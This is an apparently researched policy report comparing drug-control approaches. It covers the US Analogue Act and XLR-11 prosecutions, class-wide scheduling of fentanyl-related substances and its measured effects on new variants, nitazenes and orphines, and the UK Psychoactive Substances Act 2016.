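XLR-11 and JWH-018 share an indole, which is a pair of joined rings. XLR-11 has a ring of three carbon atoms where JWH-018 has another pair of joined rings, and a fluorine atom where JWH-018 has a hydrogen. The government's main expert, Gregory Endres, judged the structures substantially similar by his "own criteria". He accepted that the judgement was subjective and that chemists who disagreed with him were being reasonable. Gregory Dudley, a chemistry professor, testified for the defence that chemists agree XLR-11 is not "substantially similar"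 to JWH-018, whatever the phrase means. Arthur Berrier, who had helped to make these assessments at the DEA, testified that he had told the agency the structures were different. A current DEA chemist testified that they were similar, but did not rely on the same properties as Endres.

Jurors in another XLR-11 prosecution had convicted without hearing from Berrier. An appeals court found that his testimony would have differed in kind from that of the defence's paid experts. According to Techdirt, the court reasoned that prosecutors could not have accused him of being paid to hold his opinion, because he had formed it as part of his DEA job.

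In Nevada, the prosecutor told jurors that the chemistry was for them to decide, and the judge told them to give "substantially similar" its everyday meaning. The jurors convicted both men. The analogue counts also supported a charge of running a continuing criminal enterprise, which carries a minimum prison sentence of 20 years. A Texas jury acquitted the retailer Gas Pipe of every Analogue Act charge over Zencense products that contained XLR-11.

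The Ninth Circuit upheld the Nevada convictions in December 2023, ruling that two structures can be substantially similar if they share a significant core and the remaining differences do not materially change the drug's relevant characteristics. Felman and colleagues objected that indoles are so common that, under this rule, the drug's effect would decide nearly every case. They have a point, but they leave out part of the shared core. One of the chemists whose reports they attached identified it as an indole with two further groups attached at particular positions, which is much less common than a bare indole.

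In *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, Prelogar, Argentieri and Romano (2024) asked the justices not to hear the case. The Supreme Court (2024) denied the petition in November. A denial lets the ruling stand without endorsing it, so the Court has still not defined "substantially similar".

### What the Act adds to a list, and what it costs

The Act's main advantage is that prosecutors can use it before a drug is listed. McFadden sold 4-MEC, among other drugs, in 2011. A jury convicted him in January 2013, but the DEA did not put 4-MEC in Schedule I until March 2014. If the law had relied only on a list, selling 4-MEC would have been legal until then.

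The Act can also apply to a drug whose listing is struck down. After a court threw out the DEA's first permanent rule on MDMA, a group of manufacturers argued that the drug had not been an analogue between November 1986, when that rule took effect, and 27 January 1988, when the agency formally withdrew it. Logan rejected this argument. MDMA had been an analogue of MDA since the Act took effect on 27 October 1986, and it automatically became one again once the listing was void.

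But the Act still works only by comparison with a listed drug. A molecule that acts like fentanyl but has an unrelated structure falls outside it, at least in courts that require the structural similarity in clause (i). The Congressional Research Service adds that some synthetic drugs may also fall outside the Act because their effects are unpredictable or combine those of several drug classes.

The Department of Justice has called analogue cases burdensome compared with cases about listed drugs, because each one raises "complex chemical and scientific issues". For a listed drug, a laboratory only has to identify the substance. For an analogue, the government typically brings a chemist to compare structures and a pharmacologist to compare effects, and the defence can bring its own experts. After a conviction, the judge also has to decide which listed drug is the closest match in order to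 set the sentence. In Lane's case it was methcathinone.

Each jury decides similarity as a question of fact, so a conviction does not put the drug on any list, and the next prosecutor has to prove everything again. Sellers also learn little from a conviction, since the government, as Felman and colleagues note, does not publish the names of the drugs it considers analogues. The question is settled only when a drug is listed, as both drugs in *Demott* eventually were. With so many unlisted relatives of fentanyl on the market, these difficulties led to calls for Congress to place the whole class in Schedule I.

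## How does the law describe a whole class of fentanyl relatives?

The law starts with the fentanyl molecule and lists five ways to change it. A substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of those changes is a fentanyl-related substance (FRS). Any FRS without its own listing is in Schedule I, even if nobody has named, sold or made it. The DEA wrote this definition into a temporary order in February 2018, and Congress made it permanent in July 2025. Juries don't have to decide whether an FRS is "substantially similar" to fentanyl, because a chemist who knows the drug's structure can check it against the definition.

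### Four parts and five changes

Four parts of the fentanyl molecule matter here. The piperidine ring, in the middle, has five carbon atoms and one nitrogen atom. That nitrogen holds the phenethyl group, a two-carbon chain ending in a six-carbon ring called phenyl. A second nitrogen atom, attached to the opposite side of the piperidine ring, holds the other two parts. One is another six-carbon ring, which the law calls the aniline ring. The other is the propionyl group, a chain of three carbon atoms with an oxygen atom on the carbon nearest the nitrogen.

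The definition is now in the U.S. Congress's *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), or HALT Fentanyl Act, which covers these modifications:

- (A) A different ring at the end of the phenethyl group. Any single ring can replace the phenyl ring, with or without further atoms attached. In thiofentanyl, the new ring has five atoms, one of them sulphur.
- (B) An addition to the phenethyl group. The Act names eight kinds, which include carbon chains, halogen atoms such as fluorine, and small groups containing oxygen or nitrogen. Alpha-methylfentanyl, the drug in China White, has a methyl group on the two-carbon link.
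- (C) An addition to the piperidine ring. The same eight kinds count, and so do esters and ethers, two further groups that contain oxygen. 3-methylfentanyl has its methyl group here.
- (D) A different aniline ring. The replacement can be any single aromatic ring (a flat, stable ring like phenyl), again with or without attachments.
- (E) Another acyl group in place of propionyl. An acyl group joins the nitrogen through a carbon atom that has a double bond to oxygen. In acetyl fentanyl, the chain is one carbon shorter. That drug began the recent wave of fentanyl relatives in 2013, according to the DEA's *Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025).

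The rest of the molecule has to stay the same, so a drug falls outside the class if the two-carbon link is shorter or the piperidine ring is replaced with a different one. Benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl are excluded because their link has only one carbon. Neither has any potential for abuse, according to *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress.

China introduced its own class-wide control in May 2019. US officials told the GAO that the Chinese definition uses four structural relationships instead of five and is slightly broader because it includes some of the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

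The US class is large because a chemist can combine the changes. If each of the five headings allowed only five changes, plus the option of leaving that part of the molecule alone, there would be 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 7,776 possible molecules. All except fentanyl itself would fit the description. The real number of options is higher, since a single fluorine atom can go in three different positions on the aniline ring. The Congressional Research Service puts the class in the thousands. Probably nobody has ever made most of these molecules, and the Service notes that the effects of many are unknown.

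### Testing the definition on real drugs

Para-fluorofentanyl has one fluorine atom on the aniline ring. Modification (D) covers replacing that ring with any aromatic ring "whether or not further substituted", which includes the original ring with fluorine attached, so para-fluorofentanyl fits the description. DEA (2019) applied (D) in this way when it explained why five newly identified drugs belonged to the class. If the definition had existed in May 1981, the package that the Los Angeles police seized would have been illegal.

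Cyclopropyl fentanyl fits under (E) because its acyl group ends in a triangle of three carbon atoms, where propionyl has a short chain. But the DEA scheduled para-fluorofentanyl by name in 1986 and did the same for cyclopropyl fentanyl in a permanent order of October 2019. The Act excludes any drug that the Attorney General has scheduled individually, so neither is legally an FRS.

A drug leaves the class when it is listed by name, but it can remain in Schedule I. The class definition covered para-chlorofentanyl, which has a chlorine atom where para-fluorofentanyl has fluorine, until 18 September 2025. On that day a rule in the Federal Register (2025) listed it and six other members by name. The Schedule I rules for handling it stayed the same. The exclusion of listed drugs matters more for drugs with medical uses. Sufentanil has both a replacement ring under (A) and an ether under (C), but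 it stays in Schedule II because it is listed there.

Isotonitazene is also an opioid, but its core is a benzimidazole, a pair of joined rings. It has no piperidine ring or propionyl group, so no combination of the five modifications turns fentanyl into it, and the DEA had to list it by name.

The definition covers drugs that no list names, such as ortho-methylfentanyl, which has a methyl group on the aniline ring and is about as potent as fentanyl. CFSRE (2024) described it in December 2024 as the latest synthetic opioid to enter the recreational supply, and laboratories had already found it in fatal overdoses. The DEA schedules of 13 July 2026 still do not name it. They do name para-methylfentanyl, which differs only in where the methyl group sits on the ring, but that listing does not extend to ortho-methylfentanyl because the isomer clause that brought in 3-MMC counts a shift of position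 only for drugs in the hallucinogen part of Schedule I. Ortho-methylfentanyl was nonetheless illegal when it appeared, because it fits (D).

### The definition and the official list

The DEA's first version of the definition, in its notice of December 2017, listed no substances after the words "includes, but is not limited to, the following substances". The agency explained that it could not name every substance that might fit, and promised to publish names as it identified them. In April 2019 it published five, with the modifications that brought each one under the definition; two of them had two modifications each. The DEA stressed that all five had been illegal since 6 February 2018, whether or not it published their names.

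Congress kept this arrangement in the HALT Fentanyl Act, under which the Attorney General "may" publish a list of substances that satisfy the definition. A drug's absence from the list "does not negate the control status" of a drug that fits the definition. The definition determines what is illegal, and the list helps laboratories, customs officers and chemical suppliers recognise it. An incomplete list therefore doesn't create the gaps in the law that an incomplete ordinary schedule would.

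By July 2026, the federal regulations listed no examples in the space for them, and all five drugs from 2019 had their own listings. The regulations also still listed the class under a temporary entry with the 2018 wording. Neither fact weakens the control, because the Act applied from the day it became law and did not depend on new regulations.

The definition gives less direct notice than a list of names because a seller needs some chemistry to read it. It gives much clearer notice than the Analogue Act, since chemists for both sides can usually reach the same answer about whether a molecule fits. Prosecutors also have less to prove, because they don't have to show that the drug acts like fentanyl or that the seller meant people to consume it.

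### From a temporary order to an Act of Congress

The DEA decided to control fentanyl relatives as a class because drug-by-drug orders were not keeping up with new variants. It wrote that after each of its eight orders on fentanyl relatives since 2015, manufacturers abroad had switched to a different modification. The DEA wrote to the health department about the class on 6 November 2017 and issued the order 92 days later, about half the time it later took for isotonitazene.

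The order stretched the DEA's temporary scheduling power, since there can be no evidence that people abuse a drug nobody has made. The DEA relied on evidence about other members of the family. It said the five modifications, alone or combined, had been found to produce effects similar to fentanyl's, so it was reasonable to expect the same of members that had not yet appeared. It also said Congress had given it the power to "act proactively", before a drug caused harm. The inference was reasonable for the family as a whole, but it could not establish that every member was dangerous, because small changes can make an opioid much weaker or inactive.

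The order was due to expire on 6 February 2020, but Congress extended it that day to 6 May 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025) reports ten extensions, the last to 30 September 2025. Some were short. In December 2021, members at a House hearing were told that a new spending bill would move the deadline from the end of January to 18 February (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021). The Senate passed the HALT Fentanyl Act in March 2025, the House passed it in June, and President Trump signed it on 16 July.

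The DEA could not make the class permanent on its own because its ordinary procedure requires a separate eight-factor evaluation of each substance. The September 2025 rule on para-chlorofentanyl and six other drugs shows the kind of evidence this involves. Scientists had tested all seven in drug discrimination studies, in which animals trained to recognise morphine responded to the new drug as if it were morphine. They had also shown that each drug activates the mu-opioid receptor, the main protein through which fentanyl works. Scientists must make a molecule before they can run these tests on it.

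Even uncontested rules took a long time. The health department finished its evaluation of the seven drugs in October 2024, and the final rule came almost eleven months later, although nobody had commented or asked for a hearing. An earlier DEA rule on ten members of the class came nearly ten months after the evaluation and drew nine comments in favour and none against. A DEA rule of December 2023 listed nine more. Together with crotonyl fentanyl, listed separately in October 2020, these rules cover 27 drugs in about five years. At that rate, the DEA would need more than 180 years to list even a class of 1,000.

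### Easier research

Schedule I rules apply to scientists as well as dealers, so controlling a whole class makes it harder to find out what an untested drug in the class does. Congress tried to reduce this problem by simplifying the rules for research on all Schedule I drugs. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that before the Act, the DEA had to review and approve each study plan, even if the FDA was reviewing it too.

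A researcher can now send the DEA a notice instead. The notice must give the name and quantity of the drug, with evidence that the study qualifies and that state law allows it. A scientist who already has a Schedule I or II research registration can begin 30 days later without waiting for approval. For anyone else, the DEA has 45 days to grant a registration or start proceedings to refuse one.

A study qualifies if it is part of an FDA-authorised investigation of a new drug, or if the health, defence or veterans' department runs or funds it. A privately funded laboratory that wants to screen untested fentanyl relatives but does not yet have FDA authorisation still has to use the older route.

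The Act also lets colleagues at one institution work under a single researcher's registration, which can cover several sites in the same city or county. Researchers can make small quantities of a drug for their own studies without registering as manufacturers. If a drug enters Schedule I while a registered Schedule I researcher is studying it, the work can continue as long as the researcher applies within 90 days to add the drug to the registration.

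### Minimum sentences and the way out

For most Schedule I drugs, a first conviction for selling carries no minimum sentence unless someone dies or suffers serious injury. Fentanyl and its analogues are an exception. Selling ten grams of a mixture containing a fentanyl analogue brings at least five years in prison, and selling 100 grams brings at least ten. The HALT Fentanyl Act adds fentanyl-related substances (FRS) to these provisions by name.

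That addition settled whether the minimum sentences for analogues still applied to fentanyl's relatives once the government had scheduled them. A defendant could argue that they did not, because the Analogue Act excludes scheduled drugs from its definition of "analogue". A federal trial court in western New York rejected that argument in *United States v. McCray* (2018), and Congress endorsed the ruling in the HALT Fentanyl Act. More than 100 civil rights groups had opposed class-wide scheduling because it would expose more people to minimum sentences.

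These penalties apply even if a member of the class turns out to be harmless, and the Act contains no quick way to remove it. Congress can still remove a drug from the schedules by statute, and the DEA can do so through its ordinary procedure, but the GAO notes that the DEA needs evidence that the drug has a medical use or no potential for abuse. So someone has to gather evidence to get an FRS removed, though none was needed to list it. A mistaken temporary order expires, as the ban on benzylfentanyl did, but a drug mistakenly included in the class now stays there until the DEA or Congress removes it.

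Lawmakers had other options. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed permanent class-wide control with a faster procedure for rescheduling members of the class that proved less dangerous. The SIFT and TEST bills of the 2023–2024 Congress included a similar procedure, and so does the SAFE bill, introduced in the Congress that passed the HALT Fentanyl Act. The SAFE bill would also exempt FRS from the minimum sentences for fentanyl analogues and allow courts to resentence people convicted over a drug that the government later moved to a lower schedule or removed from the schedules.

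## What did class-wide control achieve, and what did it cost?

New fentanyl relatives became much rarer in the United States after the DEA banned the whole class in February 2018. It is uncertain how much the ban contributed, because China introduced a similar ban the next year and traffickers were already moving to fentanyl itself. Since 2019, other families of synthetic opioids, which the ban does not cover, have spread to dozens of countries. The ban's harms are also hard to measure. Prosecutors rarely used it in its first two years. The first 15 members of the class the health department evaluated were all active opioids, but the class has thousands of possible members.

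### Fewer new variants

The GAO counted police laboratory reports that identified a fentanyl relative that was not individually listed. There were 7,058 in 2016 and 2017, the two years before the class order, and 787 in 2018 and 2019, roughly the two years after it, a drop of 89%.

Much of that drop comes from how the reports were sorted. Shortly before the class order, the DEA had listed 11 fentanyl relatives by name, so they no longer counted as unlisted. Laboratories reported those 11 drugs 5,065 times in 2018 and 2019. Adding those reports back brings the total to 5,852 and reduces the drop to about 17%. That figure is rough because the earlier count leaves out reports that came in after a drug got its own listing.

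The same 11 drugs show that a Schedule I listing does not take a drug off the market. Laboratories reported them 2,633 times in 2018 and 2,432 times in 2019, so dealers kept selling them at nearly the same rate.

The number of new drugs is a better measure, since the DEA aimed to stop chemists from inventing variants. The agency identified 26 new fentanyl relatives in the 25 months to January 2018 and 12 in the next 30 months. The later ones also sold much less. Laboratories reported acryl fentanyl alone 2,149 times in 2016 and 2017, more than four times as often as all 12 later drugs combined.

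Weedn, Zaney and colleagues (2021), in *Fentanyl-related substance scheduling as an effective drug control strategy*, credit class-wide control with the decline in new fentanyl relatives. They write that a new drug had at one time appeared about every two weeks, and that new fentanyl relatives "died away" in 2018. "Died away" overstates the decline, since 12 more followed, but their explanation is plausible because chemists have little reason to develop a variant that is already illegal. Most of the law enforcement officials the GAO interviewed gave the same explanation.

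R Street Institute's *When it comes to fentanyl-related substances, testing—not classwide scheduling—could save lives* objects that class-wide control is "failing to make a dent in overdose deaths". Total deaths did keep rising, but they are a poor test of the ban because fentanyl itself is outside the class. In 28 states and Washington, DC, almost 20% of opioid deaths in late 2018 involved a fentanyl relative, according to Centers for Disease Control and Prevention figures cited by the GAO. Over that year, deaths involving fentanyl rose while deaths involving its relatives fell. Nobody knows how many people died from drugs in the class, because coroners differ in which drugs they test for.

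### Two bans in fifteen months

China's ban took effect on 1 May 2019 and at first appeared to work. US customs officers made 352 seizures of fentanyl and related substances from China in fiscal 2018, but only 10 in the first ten months of fiscal 2020. Some of those 10 should not count, because three dated from 2017 and four were of inactive substances that no law controlled.

But most of the fall came before the ban. Monthly seizures from China peaked at 76 in December 2017 and had fallen to three by May 2018, a year before the Chinese law took effect. US officials offered the GAO several explanations. The Chinese government may have warned manufacturers in advance, although the officials could not say when. The DEA had announced its own class ban in November 2017. Customs officers were also getting better at searching the post, and traffickers may have changed their routes in response.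 The post and express carriers together accounted for 96% of the seizures from China.

Over the same period, seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669, and the monthly average from all countries rose from 66 to 92. According to US officials, Chinese producers largely stopped exporting finished fentanyl to the United States and sold precursors, the chemicals used to make it, to criminal groups in Mexico. These counts are a poor measure of the number of doses, because fentanyl posted from China was typically over 90% pure, while fentanyl brought overland from Mexico averaged less than 10%.

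The Department of Justice noticed that the Mexican seizures were more often plain fentanyl than one of its variants, and suggested that the US class ban might be the reason. Alternatively, the new producers may never have had much use for variants, since a group that makes an illegal drug in a hidden laboratory and smuggles it across the border in a car gains little from a gap in the drug schedules.

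The customs data cannot settle this, because they record fentanyl and its relatives in a single category. The US order also took effect across the whole country on the same day, so there was no comparison group. The GAO had only two years of later laboratory data and did not try to estimate the effect of either ban.

### Prosecutions and sentences

The Congressional Research Service gives these figures for people sentenced in federal court for trafficking:

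| Fiscal year | Fentanyl | Fentanyl analogues | Analogue cases under the class order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 895 | 126 | 2 |
| 2020 | 1,023 | 122 | 1 |
| 2021 | 1,533 | 123 | No data |
| 2022 | 2,366 | 145 | No data |
| 2023 | 3,085 | 269 | No data |
| 2024 | 3,639 | 348 | No data |

"Analogue" is broader here than in the Analogue Act and includes fentanyl relatives scheduled by name. The number of sentences for analogues nearly tripled, but the number for fentanyl quadrupled, so analogues fell from 12% to 9% of the combined total. The figures after 2020 do not separate drugs controlled as part of the class from drugs listed by name, so nobody can tell from them whether prosecutors began to use the class-wide control more.

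According to the GAO, federal prosecutors had brought eight cases under the class order by December 2020, slightly more than the number of sentences. Four were against people acting alone and four against street-level dealers in larger organisations. The order made little difference to investigations, because agents usually don't know which drugs they have seized until a laboratory identifies them.

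Such small numbers are consistent with both sides of the argument. The ban may have deterred chemists from making new variants, leaving few cases to bring, or prosecutors may have needed it so rarely that they could have managed without it.

More than 100 organisations took the second view in a letter to Congress, Human Rights Watch's *Groups Urge US to End Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl-related Substances* (2021). They argued that the Analogue Act already made harmful fentanyl-related drugs illegal, and that the Department of Justice had claimed a "very good track record" in using it. They said that having to prove a new drug is harmful protects defendants and should not be a burden when the drug is dangerous.

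Prosecutors told the GAO that juries are too unpredictable in Analogue Act cases. In three cases involving the same drug, which was unrelated to fentanyl, two courts treated it as an analogue and one did not. Some offices therefore avoid the Act whenever they can, and they can usually bring another charge. At least 143 of the 194 fentanyl analogue cases filed in fiscal 2019 also involved another Schedule I drug, such as heroin. But officials said that charging the other drug instead may bring a lighter sentence.

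The letter's other main objection was to the sentences. The five-year minimum can apply even if a mixture contains only a trace of a fentanyl relative that the seller did not know about. In 2019, 68% of the people sentenced for fentanyl analogues were people of colour, and more than half of the prosecutions were of street-level dealers or others in minor roles. These are serious criticisms of the minimum sentences, but they have little to do with class-wide control, which accounted for only two of that year's 126 analogue sentences. The letter also cites a 5,000% increase in analogue prosecutions between 2015 and 2019, a period that began more than two years before the class order.

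### Harmless drugs and lost research

In a second letter, in October 2021, Human Rights Watch (2021) called it "certain" that drugs with no potential for abuse would end up in Schedule I. By March of that year, the health department had evaluated 15 members of the class and found that all of them activated opioid receptors and had a high potential for abuse. But they were a biased sample, because the DEA had picked them from drugs that police laboratories had already found, and dealers have no reason to keep selling a variant that has no effect. The results are much weaker evidence about the thousands of members that nobody has sold.

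The April letter gives benzylfentanyl as its example of an inactive relative, although the definition excludes that drug. The exclusion may not have protected everyone, since defendants' advocates told the GAO of at least three Schedule I prosecutions over benzylfentanyl after 2018, including one in which prosecutors sought the minimum sentence. Federal prosecutors thought charges over an inactive member of the class were unlikely, but they had no written guidance for such cases.

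Some drugs that fit the structural description are useful medicines. By 2021, the DEA had listed 31 such drugs by name, and five of them (16%) were in Schedule II because doctors use them. One is remifentanil, a painkiller for surgery. The 31 are also a biased sample, because companies had gone looking for medicines. *Antinociceptive Effect and Hyperalgesia of Fentanyl and Its Analogues* counts more than 1,400 fentanyl relatives in the scientific literature. Researchers have investigated many of them as possible medicines but have not brought them to market.

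The class order put every unlisted member under the research rules for Schedule I. Between February 2018 and January 2020, the DEA approved all 28 applications to study members of the class, and it told the GAO that the order had not impeded research. Half of the applicants had an answer within 56 days of completing their application, but the longest wait was 216 days.

That record covers only scientists who applied, and 19 of the 28 already had a Schedule I registration. National Institutes of Health officials said that state, university and federal approvals can together take more than a year. One researcher at a small institution told the GAO that he had no registration because he could not manage the paperwork without support. Of the 27 approvals still active in 2020, 13 were for detecting the drugs and six were for DEA contract work.

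Weedn and colleagues accept that the objection about research "may have some merit", but they weigh it against the number of deaths. They add that drug companies had not complained and were not studying members of the class. The companies may have had no interest in these drugs, or the Schedule I rules may have put them off. In an article written after Congress made the ban permanent, the R Street Institute takes the second possibility seriously and points out that naloxone, which reverses overdoses, closely resembles morphine. The 2025 Act removed some of the paperwork, mainly for studies with federal funding or FDA authorisation.

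### Nitazenes and orphines

The R Street article also warns that a ban based on structure can miss drugs with the same effect. Nitazenes have the same effect as fentanyl, through the same receptor, but a different chemical skeleton. Early pharmacology papers had already described them, and the review *Old Drugs and New Challenges* suggests that illicit chemists went back to those papers as the DEA scheduled more fentanyl relatives.

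Isotonitazene appeared in Europe, Canada and the United States in 2019. *The threat of nitazenes and orphines*, a summary by the United Nations drugs office (UNODC), counts at least 34 nitazenes in 37 countries since then. In 2024, 29 countries reported nitazenes and 18 reported fentanyl relatives. Fentanyl and its relatives still do more harm overall, especially in North America, but nitazenes are often more potent.

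*Evaluation of Short-Term Stability of Different Nitazenes Psychoactive Opioids* and *Collaborative harm reduction efforts lead to the first detection of 5-cyano isotodesnitazene* both attribute the rise of nitazenes to the fentanyl bans in their introductions, but they are laboratory studies of other questions. The timing fits the American ban somewhat better than the Chinese one, since isotonitazene appeared the year after the American order and in the same year as China's law. The review *Nitazenes* also records ten nitazene deaths in Moscow in 1998 and a man-made supply in Utah in 2003, long before either ban. The bans probably made nitazenes more attractive to sellers, but there may have been other reasons to make them.

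The United States still controls nitazenes by name, though prosecutors can try to treat an unlisted one as an analogue of a listed one. A 2025 bill in Congress called for class-wide control to "preemptively address the proliferation of new analogs". Another bill, the *STOP Nitazenes Act*, would also ban the family as a class, but congress.wiki (2026) shows no progress since the bill's introduction on 18 March 2026.

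China has banned nitazenes by their core structure. According to CFSRE's *Emerging Global Synthetic Opioid Threats* (2026), nitazenes declined in late 2025 and another family, the orphines, replaced them. The first orphine, brorphine, reached Europe around 2019 and the United States in 2020, and several governments, including the American one, soon controlled it by name. CFSRE thinks these controls encouraged chemists to diversify, but the link is weak because the new variants appeared about four years later. UNODC dates the variants to 2024, before nitazenes declined, so China's ban may have expanded an existing market for orphines.

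Orphines are outside the US fentanyl class too. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import and Export Controls to Be Imposed on Synthetic Opioids* (2026) gives the full chemical name of cychlorphine, which shows a piperidine ring like fentanyl's. But only one carbon atom links that ring's nitrogen to the next ring, and the class definition requires two. On 1 July 2026, the DEA gave notice that it would temporarily list cychlorphine and three other orphines by name, and it planned to issue the order on 31 July, according to the drug policy magazine Filter.

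Synthetic cannabinoids had followed a similar course. In 2012, Congress banned those that belonged to any of five structural classes and acted on the cannabinoid receptor. *The Spicy Story of Cannabimimetic Indoles* shows that the DEA still had to issue emergency orders for new ones in seven of the next nine years, starting with XLR-11 and two others in 2013. China introduced its own class control in 2021, but this did not end the need for new listings, and the DEA issued another order in December 2023. That order does not show whether new cannabinoids became rarer after the Chinese ban, because some of those it listed may have been on sale before 2021.

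The evidence suggests that class-wide control discourages small changes to a known drug. New fentanyl relatives became rarer and sold less, while nitazenes, which the United States lists one at a time, kept diversifying. This comparison is suggestive but not controlled, since the same sellers could move from one family to the other.

The claim that a class ban reduces the supply of dangerous opioids has much less support. Dealers went on selling fentanyl and its listed relatives, and new families of opioids appeared outside the definition. Banning each new family as a class would discourage variants within it, but would also burden more research. *A µ-opioid receptor superagonist analgesic with minimal adverse effects* describes a new nitazene, from one of these families, that might treat both pain and opioid addiction.

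## What happens when a law defines drugs by their effect?

A law that defines drugs by their effect can cover a new drug before any official knows about it. The United Kingdom passed such a law in 2016. The law nearly ended the open sale of "legal highs", but new drugs kept appearing and street dealers took over part of the trade. Many ordinary products also fit the definition, so Parliament had to exempt alcohol, coffee and medicines. Britain has since put nitazenes, among other drugs, under an older and stricter law that defines drugs by name and chemical structure.

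### The British definition and its exemptions

The UK Parliament's *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* covers any non-exempt substance that "is capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it". An effect is psychoactive if the substance stimulates or depresses the central nervous system and so changes the person's "mental functioning or emotional state". Breathing in fumes counts as consuming. The definition does not mention chemistry or harm and sets no minimum strength.

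On its own, the definition would cover a cup of tea. Schedule 1 of the Act therefore exempts:

- drugs already controlled under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, Britain's main list of illegal drugs
- medicinal products
- alcohol
- nicotine and tobacco
- caffeine
- ordinary food and drink

An alcoholic product loses its exemption if it contains another psychoactive substance, so a seller cannot get round the Act by dissolving a synthetic cannabinoid in vodka. Ministers can add exemptions with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, after consulting the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), the government's expert panel. They can later remove exemptions they have added, but not the original ones. Schedule 2 exempts health care and any research that a recognised ethics body has approved, so scientists face a much lighter burden than they do under Schedule I in the United States.

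Under the Act, making, supplying, importing or exporting a psychoactive substance carries up to seven years in prison. Possession is an offence only if the person intends to supply the drug or is in a prison or similar institution. Buying a drug from a foreign website for personal use is still illegal, because it counts as importing. A supplier can be guilty without knowing that the substance is psychoactive, if he ought to have suspected it. But he must know that someone is likely to take it for its effects, or be reckless about that.

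That last requirement answers one of the early objections. Barrister Blogger's *The Psychoactive Substances Act is a bad law* (2016) pointed out that the definition probably includes flowers, incense and air freshener, but accepted that nobody would prosecute a florist. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) reported no known harm to legitimate trade, and ministers had not needed to change the exemptions.

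### How prosecutors prove the effect

Prosecutors do not have to show that the drug affected anyone in the case. A forensic laboratory first identifies the compound by matching it to a reference sample. If government scientists have already tested that compound in vitro (on cells or tissue, not on people), they supply a statement of the results and an expert witness. If nobody has tested it, the police have to commission the tests and then decide whether to go ahead with the case.

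The Act therefore bans a new drug immediately, but the first prosecution may have to wait for laboratory tests. In practice, the government builds up a library of compounds it can prove to be psychoactive. This works somewhat like a list, except that a drug isn't legal just because it is missing from the library. Scotland, which requires corroborated evidence, had no suitable evidence packs until May 2017, and prosecutions there started a year after the Act took effect. Defendants in several synthetic cannabinoid cases argued that in-vitro tests were not enough, but the judges disagreed.

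### Laughing gas as a medicine

Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, caused more trouble. Doctors and dentists use it as an anaesthetic, caterers use it to whip cream, and people at festivals inhale it from balloons. According to Chemistry World's *Nitrous oxide causes UK drug law confusion*, judges in Southwark and Taunton accepted in August 2017 that the gas was an exempt medicinal product, and the defendants went free.

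Four people who had already been convicted then tried the same argument in *Chapman & Ors, R v* (2017). One of them, Sonny Chapman, had 13,800 canisters in a storage unit and said they were for his catering business. The Act took its definition of a medicine from medicines law, which includes anything that people may use to modify "a physiological function". Read literally, that definition covers most recreational drugs, so the exemption for medicines would remove most of them from the ban.

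The Court of Appeal avoided that result by following an earlier European ruling that a medicine must benefit health. The canisters came from the catering trade and the defendants meant to supply the gas purely for recreation, so it was not a medicine when they supplied it. The same gas is a medicine in a maternity ward. The exemption therefore depends on the circumstances, and chemical analysis alone cannot determine whether it applies.

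The four also tried to reopen the question of whether nitrous oxide is psychoactive at all. David Nutt, a neuropsychopharmacologist at Imperial College London, wrote that nobody had proved it was psychoactive under the Act. He thought some of its effects might come from relaxed blood vessels rather than direct action on the brain. To prove a direct effect, he wanted volunteers to inhale the gas in a brain scanner while researchers measured whether less of a radioactive tracer attached to particular receptors.

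The court refused to admit this evidence. It said the law did not require such a study, and the Act did not distinguish direct from indirect effects. 25 Bedford Row's *Case Round Up*, a barristers' summary, notes that the remarks about indirect effects were not binding. The same court settled the point in *R v Rochester* (2018), ruling that indirect effects count.

### Poppers

Poppers are alkyl nitrites, liquids whose vapour gives a short high and relaxes smooth muscle. They have been in wide use since the 1960s, and many gay men use them to make sex less painful. In February 2016, a minister asked the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD) whether poppers were psychoactive under the UK's Psychoactive Substances Act. The council replied on 16 March that a psychoactive substance must have "a direct action on the brain" (ACMD, 2016; quoted in The Independent, *Poppers don't actually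 fall under the Government's legal highs ban, ACMD says*). Poppers widen blood vessels outside the brain's protective barrier, so the council thought that the Act did not cover them and that they needed no exemption. Ministers had believed the Act would ban poppers, so ten weeks before it took effect, the government and its own scientists disagreed about whether it covered them.

After *Rochester*, the council's reasoning no longer held. In *Alkyl nitrites (“poppers”)*, ACMD accepts that the Act covers poppers and describes how sellers label the bottles as room deodoriser or leather cleaner to avoid it. In a letter to the Home Secretary, *Alkyl nitrites* (2024), the council recommended an exemption, although it knew of no prosecutions. By then, the legal status of poppers had been in doubt for almost six years.

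The exemption would be hard to draft. The council's wording would protect people who sell poppers for the high as well as those who sell them for sex, because the same product is used for both. It would not cover isobutyl nitrite, which safety law already bans as a carcinogen. The 2016 Act also repealed an older law against selling products with intoxicating fumes to under-18s, so the council asked for new rules to keep poppers away from children.

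### What the Act achieved

The Home Office review is the main evaluation of the Act. It calls the drugs the Act covers "new psychoactive substances", though some, like nitrous oxide, are old.

| Measure | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 16–59 who used one in the past year, England and Wales | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| People aged 16–24 who did so | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Users who last got theirs from a shop | 25% | 13% |
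| Users who last got theirs from a stranger | 2% | 8% |
| Related deaths, England and Wales | 42 | 30 |
| Related deaths, Scotland | 125 | 304 |
| Adults in treatment for them in prisons and other secure settings, England | 3,609 | 4,816 |
| Newly identified substances in the UK | 8 | 8 |

The Act's clearest success was with shops. Within six months, police counted 31 shops that had closed and 332 retailers that had stopped selling these drugs. Of 104 British websites that sold them, 68 closed or dropped the products when the Act took effect, and another 17 said they were moving to other EU countries. Many sellers stopped before the police had to act. One officer reported that 14 of the 24 shops in his area closed in the final week before the Act took effect. Shopkeepers risked losing their leases and business licences, and they could no longer argue that the products were technically legal.

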